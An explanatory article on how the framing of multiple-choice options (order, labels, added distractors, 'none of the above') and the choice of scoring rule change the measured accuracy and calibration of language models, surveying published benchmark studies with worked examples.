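# How the framing of answer options changes the measured accuracy and uncertainty of AI models

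## How a list of answer options becomes a score

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways to measure a large language model's knowledge. A tester gives the model a question with a list of possible answers, finds out which one it selects, and checks that against the answer key. Standard sets of these questions, called benchmarks, cover subjects such as school science, law, medicine and common sense. Researchers also use them to test whether a model's confidence is high when its answer is right and low when it is wrong.

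A list of answer options makes grading easy because nobody has to judge free-form answers. But the test's designer could give the same question ten options instead of four, put the correct option last, or add "none of the above" at the end, and each of these changes can affect a model's measured accuracy and uncertainty. Part of the effect comes from the model responding differently to different text, and part comes from the scoring formula, which may assign a different number to the same probabilities.

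*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, illustrates the multiple-choice format with a grade-school science question about which material makes up most of Earth's core. The options are (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz. These four form the option set, and the letters are option labels. Iron, the option counted as correct, is the key, and the other three are distractors. An option's label is distinct from its text and its position. In this version of the question, the key has the text "iron", the label "B" and the second position in the list.

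### Reading an answer out of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The way to get an answer that needs the least computation uses these probabilities directly. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. In an invented example, these are 0.08 for A (basalt), 0.48 for B (iron), 0.20 for C (magma) and 0.04 for D (quartz). They add up to 0.80 because the model also gives some probability to other openings, such as "The" or "Sure". Dividing each by 0.80 normalises them, so that they add up to 1: 0.10 for basalt, 0.60 for iron, 0.25 for magma and 0.05 for quartz. The model's answer is then iron, and its confidence, the probability of the selected answer, is 0.60. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for models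 that handle images as well as text, normalises over the valid answer codes in this way.

The division discards whatever the model would have written instead of a bare letter, which can be a lot for chat models. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the answer the model then wrote. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, whose accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its letters. For Mixtral 8x7B they differed on 9.0% of questions, and the two accuracies were nearly the same. These models date from 2023, and the mismatch was smaller for the larger Llama models, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

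 The mechanism itself applies to any model that opens its reply with something other than a letter.

Access to these probabilities is also limited. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for programmers, describes a setting that returns at most five of the most likely tokens at each position, so at least half the labels of a ten-option question get no probability. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, may return no probabilities at all. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to that effect for the GPT-5 series, and a user's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Research on letter probabilities therefore tends to use older models and models with downloadable weights.

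Another method leaves the list out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each option's full text as a continuation of the question. Gu and colleagues call this the cloze formulation. An option's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are negative, so longer answers are at a disadvantage. A common word such as "iron" also has an advantage over a rarer one such as "basalt". Testers correct for length by dividing the score by the number of characters or tokens, and for commonness by subtracting the log-probability of the same text without the question. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one by dividing exp(s) for each option's score s by the sum of exp(s) over all the options.

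These choices can change results substantially. Gu and colleagues collected published results for the same models on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored nearly the same under cloze scoring, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but 67.6% and 78.6% when the prompt included lettered options. How token probabilities are combined into a score for a sentence also matters. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) scored a whole statement for each candidate answer and found that one small model's confidence never exceeded 0.5 when they averaged the token log-probabilities instead of summing them.

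A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A model whose letter probability for iron is 0.60 might reply "iron, 90%". *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues found these percentages to be mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly multiples of five. Asking for a percentage can also change the answer. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a prompt requesting a stated confidence and a prompt for reading token probabilities led to the same option on only 73% of multiple-choice questions in African languages.

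Repeated sampling doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The tester asks the question twenty times, with the model drawing its tokens at random, and counts how often each answer appears. Twelve replies of "iron" give a confidence of 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.11. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines "consistency" as this kind of proportion. Kissling and colleagues instead reworded each statement five ways and counted agreement across the wordings. For models that reason before answering, sampling is often more informative than the final letter's probability, because once the model has concluded in writing that the answer is iron, it is nearly certain to choose B.

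The names of these methods don't reliably indicate what someone measured. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" to refer to the digits of a stated confidence, not to option labels. The method averages the ten digits that could follow "0.", weighted by their probabilities.

Finally, the model can write its answer freely, and a program then extracts the answer from the text. The program may use search patterns, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter, or it may be another language model trained to extract answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that discusses deserts for a few lines and ends by saying that the most probable answer may be C. A had the highest letter probability, and the search patterns found nothing, but the extraction model and a human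 reader both found C, the correct answer. Across eight models of one to eight billion parameters that reasoned before answering, average accuracy on a cleaned-up version of MMLU was 57.6% with search patterns and 60.3% with the extraction model. The search patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the replies.

Parsing is nonetheless normal practice for current models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, extracts answers by pattern matching for one test with four options and another with ten, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's main index now contains no multiple-choice test. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in September because models had saturated it. A parsed answer is marked right or wrong, and it provides no probabilities unless the tester repeats the question or asks the model for them.

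### From probabilities to scores

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the selected option is the key. On the Earth's core question it is 1, and it would still be 1 if iron had led magma by a hair. Suppose that question belongs to a test of twenty four-option questions and the model gets fourteen right, for an accuracy of 0.70. Uniform guessing would score 1/N with N options, here 0.25, which is the chance level. Chance-corrected accuracy is

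(a − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N) = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60,

so that guessing scores zero and perfection scores one. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, apply the same correction and also raise any negative result to zero.

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread across the options, regardless of which option is correct. It is minus the sum of p ln p over the options, where p is each option's probability. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05 give an entropy of 1.03. For four options, entropy ranges from zero, when the model is completely certain of one option, to ln 4, or 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

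The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the key, here ln 0.60 = −0.51. Its negative, 0.51, is the log loss. Neither depends on how the other 0.40 is divided among the distractors. If the model assigns the key a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite.

The Brier score does take account of the distractors. It is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the key and 0 for the rest:

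0.10² + (0.60 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.235.

A lower Brier score is better, and an even spread of probability over four options scores 0.75. Both the Brier score and the log score are strictly proper. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) explains that this means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually hold.

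A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy across many answers, so that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.60 and ten with a confidence of 0.90, and gets seven right in each group. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.15.

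ECE can be low even when confidence doesn't distinguish likely successes from likely failures. If the same model had put 0.70 on every answer, its ECE would be zero. Papers also bin predictions differently. *OmniDecisionBench* uses fifteen bins of equal width, while Kissling and colleagues use twenty bins with equal numbers of predictions and call the result adaptive calibration error.

### Several scores named Brier

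Many papers compute a Brier score from the selected answer alone, comparing its confidence with 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For the Earth's core question, this gives (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 instead of 0.235. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines the score this way, as do Kissling and colleagues, who note that a complete assessment would cover all the options. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) instead sums over every option. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses what it calls a "reduced multiclass scoring rule" because its interface records only an answer and a confidence.

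The two versions differ in more than scale, because only the all-options score depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. If the model had put its remaining 0.40 entirely on magma, the all-options score would have worsened from 0.235 to 0.32, and the right-or-wrong score would have stayed at 0.16. A score of 0.25 also means something different in each version. Always stating 50% gives a right-or-wrong score of 0.25, whereas an all-options score of 0.25 on four-option questions is far better than guessing.

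*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses another version for a single written guess. A right answer given with probability q scores 1 − (1 − q)², a wrong one scores −q², and higher is better. Its appendix includes a warning that this differs from the Brier score in related work. "Iron, 60%" would score 0.84, so the same correct answer at the same confidence can receive a Brier score of 0.235, 0.16 or 0.84, depending on the paper.

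The log score also has a reduced form. If the correct answer had been magma, the full version would use the probability assigned to magma, giving ln 0.25 = −1.39. *WorldReasoner* uses the reduced form, which would take one minus the confidence in the selected answer, giving ln 0.40 = −0.92.

### What can change in the list

Experiments on answer options mostly make one of these changes:

- Reorder or relabel: move iron from second place to last, or replace the letters with numbers.
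- Add or remove a distractor, such as "granite".
- Add a catch-all option, such as "none of the above", which stands for every answer not listed. It is wrong while iron remains in the list and becomes the key if the tester takes iron out.
- Split or merge categories: replace "basalt" and "quartz" with the single option "basalt or quartz", or do the reverse.
- Remove the list, and ask what Earth's core mostly consists of.

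Reordering the options doesn't change the set of possible answers, so any effect on the probabilities must come from the model or the read-out method. The other changes can affect the meaning of the question, what counts as a good score, or both.

### Did the model change, or the score?

Merging two answer options can change a score even when the model's new probabilities agree with its old ones. If the model gives "basalt or quartz" exactly 0.15, the sum of the two old probabilities, and leaves iron and magma unchanged, accuracy and the log score stay the same. But the all-options Brier score rises from 0.235 to 0.245, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.94, and the chance level rises from 25% to 33%.

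Log loss can also change while accuracy stays the same. If reordering changed the probabilities to 0.45 for iron and 0.40 for magma, accuracy would still be 1, so a table of accuracies would not show that the log loss had risen from 0.51 to 0.80.

In cloze scoring, the model never sees the list of options, so adding "granite" cannot affect the likelihood of "iron". But if granite's likelihood is a sixth of iron's, dividing by the new total lowers iron's reported probability from 0.60 to 0.55. For this reason, Qian and colleagues distinguish the correct answer's probability relative to the listed options from its probability on its own.

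The probabilities a model assigns to an answer also depend on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each model's answer fixed and varied only that text. Across five open models and four datasets, the average token-based confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. These answers were mostly free text. When the models chose among lettered options, the effect on the comparison between stated and token-based calibration was much smaller for four of the five. Still, a change in a model's probabilities means little unless the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

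Published comparisons often change both the prompt and the processing of the model's output. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two evaluation setups and got largely reversed orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6. One setup used cloze scoring and accuracy; the other used lettered options and the probability of the correct answer. The setups also differed in length correction, rescaling and averaging. The lettered list changes what the model reads, while the rescaling and averaging only process its output. The reversal alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

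A tester who has probabilities for every option can separate the effect of the scoring formula from the effect of changes in the model's probabilities. Before asking the model again, the tester scores the old probabilities using the new list. For the merged question, this raises the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.245. If the model then scores 0.300 on the three-option version, the total rise is 0.065. The formula accounts for 0.010 of that and the model's changed probabilities for 0.055.

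## Reordering the options

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) tests the effect of reordering options on two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and GPT-4. The questions covered common sense (five options each), logical deduction (three), and abstract algebra, high school chemistry and professional law (four).

One study used the answer key to search for the order of options that helped the model most on each question and the order that hurt it most. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57% with the original orders, 80% with the most favourable ones and 27% with the least favourable. Its smallest gap between the most and least favourable orders was 13 points, on logical deduction, where it scored 92% with the original orders. InstructGPT's gaps ranged from 43 to 74 points.

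Best-case accuracy counts a question as right if the model answers it correctly in at least one order of the options, and worst-case accuracy counts it only if the model answers correctly in every order. A tester who shuffles the options will see much smaller differences than the gap between these two figures. Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 four-option questions and makes a new random guess on the other 300 whenever the order changes. Across all 24 orders, its best-case accuracy is almost 100% and its worst-case accuracy is 70%. Any single shuffle gives about 77.5%, and two shuffles typically differ by about one percentage point.

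Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options at random in *The Order Effect*. On MMLU, GPT-4o's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) stayed at 0.83, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.76 to 0.73. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, GPT-4o's score fell by less than 0.01 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.02. Later papers sometimes confuse the effect of shuffling with the gap between the best and worst orders. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) write in *SCOPE* that shuffling can raise GPT-4's accuracy by up to 75%, but the gap of roughly that size was between InstructGPT's worst and best orders.

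Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices, and that position then decides which one it picks. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. Many of these questions had near-synonyms as leading options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". Putting the two leading choices first and last tended to strengthen the effect, and putting them next to each other tended to weaken it.

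### A preference for the letter or for the place

A model that answers A too often may favour the letter "A" or whichever option comes first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to distinguish these two biases in 20 models. They first showed how much accuracy could change when they moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D.

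They then used the standard deviation to measure how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. Shuffling the labels, so that "B" could mark the first option or the last, separated letter from position but only reduced the imbalance to 5.1. Removing the labels reduced it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for particular label tokens was the main cause, with a smaller and less consistent preference for position. For two of the Llama 2 models, for example, removing the labels slightly increased the imbalance on MMLU and ARC.

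Newer evidence suggests that position plays a larger role, at least for some models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used questions from Ukraine's exam for judges and replaced the usual letters for option labels with Cyrillic letters or digits. A tendency to avoid the first option remained almost unchanged.

### Four shifts of one question

If a preference for labels distorts the probabilities, a tester can either average it out or estimate it and divide it out. Both methods start with cyclic shifts, in which the last option moves to the front repeatedly until every option has been paired once with each letter, which takes four shifts for four options.

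The table shows a hypothetical model that doubles the odds of whichever option is labeled B. The first row gives the probabilities from the question about Earth's core.

| Options at A, B, C, D | Basalt | Iron | Magma | Quartz | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt, iron, magma, quartz | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | iron |
| quartz, basalt, iron, magma | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.06 | iron |
| magma, quartz, basalt, iron | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.13 | iron |
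| iron, magma, quartz, basalt | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.05 | magma |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.07 | iron |

The average combines the probabilities for each option's text, whichever letter it appears behind. Iron gets (0.60 + 0.375 + 0.40 + 0.316) / 4 = 0.42, so the model still answers iron, but with much less confidence than in the first row. The all-options Brier score of the averaged probabilities is 0.487. That is worse than the first row's 0.235, which was lower because the key was behind the favoured letter, but better than 0.514, the mean of the four rows' separate scores. The averaged probabilities can never score worse than that mean, because the Brier score penalises large errors disproportionately.

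Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging flattened the distributions of real models. This should improve the calibration of an overconfident model, but it could make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

Their own method, PriDe, works out the preference explicitly. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter multiplied by its belief in the option behind it. Across the four shifts each letter meets each option once. If the tester takes the average logarithm of each letter's probability, the beliefs therefore contribute the same amount to every letter, and only the preferences differ:

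preference for a letter ∝ exp(average over the shifts of ln P(letter)).

For the table, this gives 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.2 for D. Dividing the first row by these numbers and rescaling gives 0.14 for basalt, 0.43 for iron, 0.36 for magma and 0.07 for quartz, close to the average in the last row. The calculation doesn't require an answer key. It recovers the preference exactly here because the example satisfies the assumption, but a real model's preference may vary from question to question.

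PriDe's advantage is that it needs fewer runs. Zheng and colleagues estimated the preference on about 5% of the questions and applied the result to the rest. With four options, this takes about 1.15 runs per question, compared with 4 for cyclic averaging and 24 for every possible order. With ten options, cyclic averaging takes 10 runs per question, and using every order takes about 3.6 million.

The method needs label probabilities or a substitute for them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues used 100 sampled answers as the substitute. The method doesn't carry over directly to systems that score each option without producing a label. *Maya a1* (2026) examines order effects in one such system, Laya. Systems that encode the options as an unordered set have no order to correct for.

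### Right on average, or right every time

The same four runs can give quite different scores, depending on the scoring rule. The model in the table is right in three orders out of four, so its mean accuracy on the question is 0.75. Averaging each option's probability across the four orders and picking the option with the highest average gives a score of 1. Counting the question as right only if the model is right in every order gives 0.

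Mean accuracy estimates the score a model would get on a test with randomly ordered options. The averaged probabilities describe a different system, which runs the model four times before answering. The all-orders score is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every tested order, which is probably closest to what people mean when they say a model "knows" something.

This score is also demanding, and its chance baseline depends on the guessing strategy. Someone who guesses afresh for each order gets all four right on 0.4% of questions. Someone who always answers A never does, and someone who picks one option's text at random and sticks with it does so on 25% of questions. All three have a mean accuracy of 25%. Randomness in the model's sampling also lowers the score. A model that is right on 95% of runs, regardless of order, gets all four right only 81% of the time.

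Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, examined what lies between these measures. They ran 41 open-weight models through every cyclic shift on 12 benchmarks and recorded the flip rate, the share of questions on which the selected text changes with the order. A question that doesn't flip contributes one answer to each letter, so only flips can make a model's choice of letters uneven. It follows that

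spread of answers over letters = flip rate × skew of the flipped answers,

where the spread and the skew are both standard deviations. A model can have many flips with a slight lean towards A or few flips with a strong lean, and a single bias score will not distinguish them.

The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic. Every flip involves at least one wrong answer, so a model with 98% mean accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them. But the relationship also held where this limit did not constrain the flip rate. Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, much as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had conjectured.

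Dividing out the letter preference made the letter choices more even but barely changed the flip rate. Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order removed about a third of the flips. Some of the answers that stopped flipping were wrong, so Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside both factors.

Overall rates can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias where one option was "unknown". Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer on 7.8% of the questions as the options rotated.

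Such disagreement can be a useful warning. *A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026) fits a statistical model to the scores that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GLM-4 give under different option orders, and uses it to decide when a model should decline to answer. On two sets of medical multiple-choice questions, the method made this decision better than existing methods, but its answers were only about as accurate as those from averaging or PriDe.

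### Questions with no right answer

A model's preference for an option letter should be easiest to see when it has nothing else to go on. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA from random words. Each of its 1,000 questions consists of five to twenty words, followed by four options of one to six words each. The option marked correct is chosen at random, so a model should score about 25%.

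Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models with the correct answers in their original random positions, then moved all the correct answers to one position at a time. With ordinary letters as labels, some models scored above 95% after the move. None averaged below 40%.

The prompt largely explains how a model could score 95% on gibberish. It began with five worked examples whose correct answers had also been moved, so a model could read five answers of "C" and reply "C" again. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, explicitly referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Repeating the pattern is a sensible guess when the question is meaningless, so the score is less troubling than it sounds. On a real test, however, the same habit could inflate scores if the correct answers to the examples and the questions share the same letter.

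Nowak and colleagues propose putting the same dash in front of every option and asking the model to write out its chosen answer in full. A second model, which represents sentences as vectors, then finds the listed option closest in meaning to that answer. With this method, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% on NonsenseQA, although Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B remained well above that level.

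Nowak and colleagues tested the two changes separately and found that writing out the answer mattered more than replacing the letters. In the earlier test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues removed the labels, but the model also had to write out the whole option. Some of the improvement they credited to the missing labels may therefore have come from writing out the answer. According to Jeong and colleagues, *Look at the Text* (2024) had also found that models were less sensitive to the position of the options when testers scored written answers instead of label probabilities.

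On five real benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance of accuracy across key positions to about a third, averaged over models and tests. The reduction ranged from ninefold on common-sense questions to none on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. On four of the benchmarks, the examples' keys moved together with the test keys, as in NonsenseQA. They did not on GPQA, where the variance roughly halved and nine of the 13 models became more stable. The GPQA result is therefore the better guide to what the protocol would do for an ordinary test. In a timing of one model, the protocol added about 3% to the computation.

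### Medical questions in seven formats

Other studies combine reordering with further changes. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, put medical exam questions to 11 models in seven formats:

- the original list;
- the key moved to position D;
- no labels;
- Roman numerals as labels;
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options;
- the key replaced by "None of the provided options";
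- no options at all.

ReAcc is the share of questions a model gets right in all seven formats. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. GPT-5-mini had an average accuracy of 84.4%, a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 82.0%, 45.6% and 50.7%, respectively. MedGemma 4B, a small model trained for medicine, had an average accuracy of 52.1% and a ReAcc of only 3.3%.

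Little of this seems to come from the order of the options. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% when "None of the provided options" replaced the correct option. ReAcc requires a correct answer in every format, so it cannot exceed the model's lowest score in any one format. This format alone therefore accounts for about 20 of the 26 points between the model's average accuracy and its ReAcc. When a model changed its answer in just one format, it was mostly because the correct option had been replaced, the model had been told to select incorrect options, or the list of options was missing. Each of these changes the task, so Cocchieri and colleagues are generous in calling all seven formats equivalent.

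Each format was run only once, and the reasoning models among the 11 sampled their answers at random. Sending the same prompt seven times would presumably have produced some of the inconsistency too.

### Reasoning models

Option order now makes almost no difference to the average accuracy of the strongest models that reason before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, first in the original order and then with the options shuffled. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.6% to 98.5%.

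Individual questions tell more. GPT-5's answer changed between right and wrong on 5 of the 1,037, and that of QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model, on 64. For two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 it changed on 25% and 30% of the questions, with about as many gains as losses. (Switches from one wrong answer to another don't appear in these counts.)

Ku interprets the balance between gains and losses as a sign of random variation rather than a preference for position. The balance alone doesn't show this, because a model that favours A will also gain about as often as it loses if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. But the models' answers showed no significant preference for any letter, and repeated sampling also suggests random variation. When asked the same question five times without shuffling, the two small models gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45%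 of the questions, and GPT-5 gave at least one different answer on 7%. These figures count any change of answer, not just changes between right and wrong, but they suggest that much of the apparent order sensitivity is ordinary sampling noise, and that a study of reordering needs a control that repeats the questions with the options in the same order.

So the effect has shrunk, though it is hard to say by how much. The large gaps of 2023 were between the best and worst orders, while Ku compared two orders. Ku's larger models also had close to perfect scores, which left little room for flips. Flips closely follow uncertainty, so harder questions would probably produce more of them.

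Ovcharov's experiment tests newer models on a harder task, choosing among four options with the question hidden. To separate a preference for certain positions from use of the options' content, Ovcharov put the correct answer at A on every item, then at B, C and D. A model that ignores the content must average 25% across the four positions, whichever letter it favours. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of items, and because the correct answer was most often at A in the original order, it scored 29.2% there, which could have been mistaken for a little knowledge. After the correction for position, GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, so both models were using the options' text.

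### Putting the key in an unpopular position

SCOPE, a method by Jeong and colleagues, tends to put the correct answer in positions that a model seldom picks when guessing. They first send the model thousands of prompts with no content, telling it to choose among random letters, and record how often it picks each position. They then place each correct answer at random, choosing each position with a probability inversely proportional to how often the model picked it.

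Suppose a model picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. SCOPE puts the key there with probabilities of 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48. A guess based on position alone is then right with probability

0.40 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.48 = 0.192.

In general, with n options and popularities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of a lucky guess is n divided by the sum of the values 1/pᵢ, which is never more than 1/n. Jeong and colleagues rightly present this as a guarantee that models cannot profit from lucky guesses. But placing the correct answers uniformly at random already gives exactly 1/n, whatever the model's preference, while SCOPE pushes a biased model below chance. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores because one favours a particular position, even though SCOPE is meant to make comparisons fair.

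SCOPE also removes the labels and tends to place the wrong option most similar to the correct answer far from it. In a preliminary test on Claude 3 Haiku, separating the two lowered the selection rate of that wrong option from 42.2% to 33.4% (apparently as a share of errors), while accuracy changed by less than a point. In another preliminary test, hiding the labels or shuffling the options each left the model's accuracy on MMLU above 64%, but doing both lowered it to 23.8%. A fault in matching the model's answers to the answer key seems a more likely cause than a loss of ability, because Nowak and colleagues also moved unlabelled options around and saw only small losses on ordinary benchmarks.

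In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 500 common-sense questions five times each. It answered 419 questions correctly in at least three of the five runs with the original lists, and 417 with SCOPE. The number it got right all five times rose from 337 to 398 with SCOPE, and the number it got wrong all five times rose from 34 to 59. Because the five runs used an identical prompt, these results show greater consistency under random sampling but don't directly measure stability under reordering.

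A more basic objection is that SCOPE corrects the score without changing the model. If someone asks a model to choose among four possible diagnoses, its answer will still be biased towards the position it tends to pick, and the person can't move the right diagnosis to another position without already knowing which one it is. Averaging over shifts and dividing out a label preference don't retrain the model either, but they can change the answer the person receives because they don't require an answer key.

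## Adding more wrong options

Adding distractors lowers accuracy even when the model knows exactly as much as before, because a lucky guess becomes less likely. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a test and guesses at random on the rest. With N options, its accuracy is

0.60 + 0.40 / N,

which gives 70% with four options, 64% with ten and 60.4% with a hundred. Chance correction removes the difference, giving 0.60 in all three cases.

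If every answer is either known or guessed in this way, going from four options to ten raises the error rate by a fifth. A model that scored 70% with four options would score 64% with ten, and one that scored 90% would score 88%. Testers can therefore calculate the expected drop from the four-option score and look for another explanation if the actual drop is larger.

Partial knowledge is one possible explanation. A model might be able to rule out two of every three distractors but have to guess among the remaining options. On a four-option question, it would guess between the correct answer and one distractor, and be right half the time. With ten options, three distractors would remain, and it would be right a quarter of the time. Its chance-corrected accuracy would halve, from 0.33 to 0.17. But if the six added distractors were so absurd that the model could rule them all out, its accuracy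 would stay at 50% and its chance-corrected accuracy would rise to 0.44. The correction is exact only for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options.

Real models seem to have partial knowledge. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. Its statistical model, which takes into account which wrong option each language model picked, predicted unseen answers better than statistical models that record only right or wrong. If the wrong answers were blind guesses, this extra detail would not have improved the predictions. A new wrong option can also resemble the correct one so closely that it attracts a model that would have answered the shorter question correctly.

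The effect also depends on the task. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared five options with eleven and found no significant difference in accuracy for GPT-4o and the Llama models on grade-school maths problems. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the difference was significant for every model, although its direction for GPT-3.5 varied between versions of the test. The maths scores may have changed so little because a model that has already calculated an answer only has to find it in the list.

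### From four options to ten

The best-known benchmark with longer option lists is *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024), a harder successor to MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote six more wrong options for each four-option question. Accuracy was 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU. GPT-4o fell from 88.7% to 72.6%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 62.7% to 35.4%. Fewer lucky guesses would account for 2.3 points of GPT-4o's drop and 7.5 points of Llama 3 8B's.

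But the questions changed too. Wang and colleagues first gave MMLU to eight small models and discarded the 5,886 of its 13,937 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. If GPT-4o got all the discarded questions right, its accuracy on the rest was about 80%, so this step alone could explain up to 8 of the 16 points it lost. About 43% of the final questions came from other sources, and many of these were college-level science and engineering problems. The drop in scores is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ten options.

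Wang and colleagues report two advantages of MMLU-Pro that could likewise come from the longer lists, the harder questions or both. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from about 2 points to 9, and the variation in scores across 24 prompts shrank from 4 or 5 points to about 2. The chance level to use when correcting MMLU-Pro scores is about 11%, because reviewers removed unsuitable options, leaving 17% of the questions with fewer than ten and an average of 9.47 per question.

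### One error among a hundred sentences

To isolate the effect of list length, a tester has to keep the questions the same. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave five models lists of Korean sentences and asked which one contained a spelling or spacing error. The answer was always one of the same 30 faulty sentences. For each faulty sentence, Lee and Son drew 1,000 random sets of correct sentences at every list length from 4 to 100 and shuffled the order each time.

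The table shows results for correct sentences drawn from the full range of difficulty. The third column is the accuracy with 100 options that the know-or-guess calculation predicts from the score with four options. The last column is the share of answers in the first ten positions minus the share of correct options there, in percentage points.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options, predicted | 100 options, observed | Excess in first ten positions |
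|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.4% | 71.7% | 2.5 |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 85.5% | 56.6% | 1.5 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 90.2% | 21.2% | 52.6 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 75.2% | 14.0% | 31.2 |

(An appendix to the study gives Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 100 options as 82.7%.)

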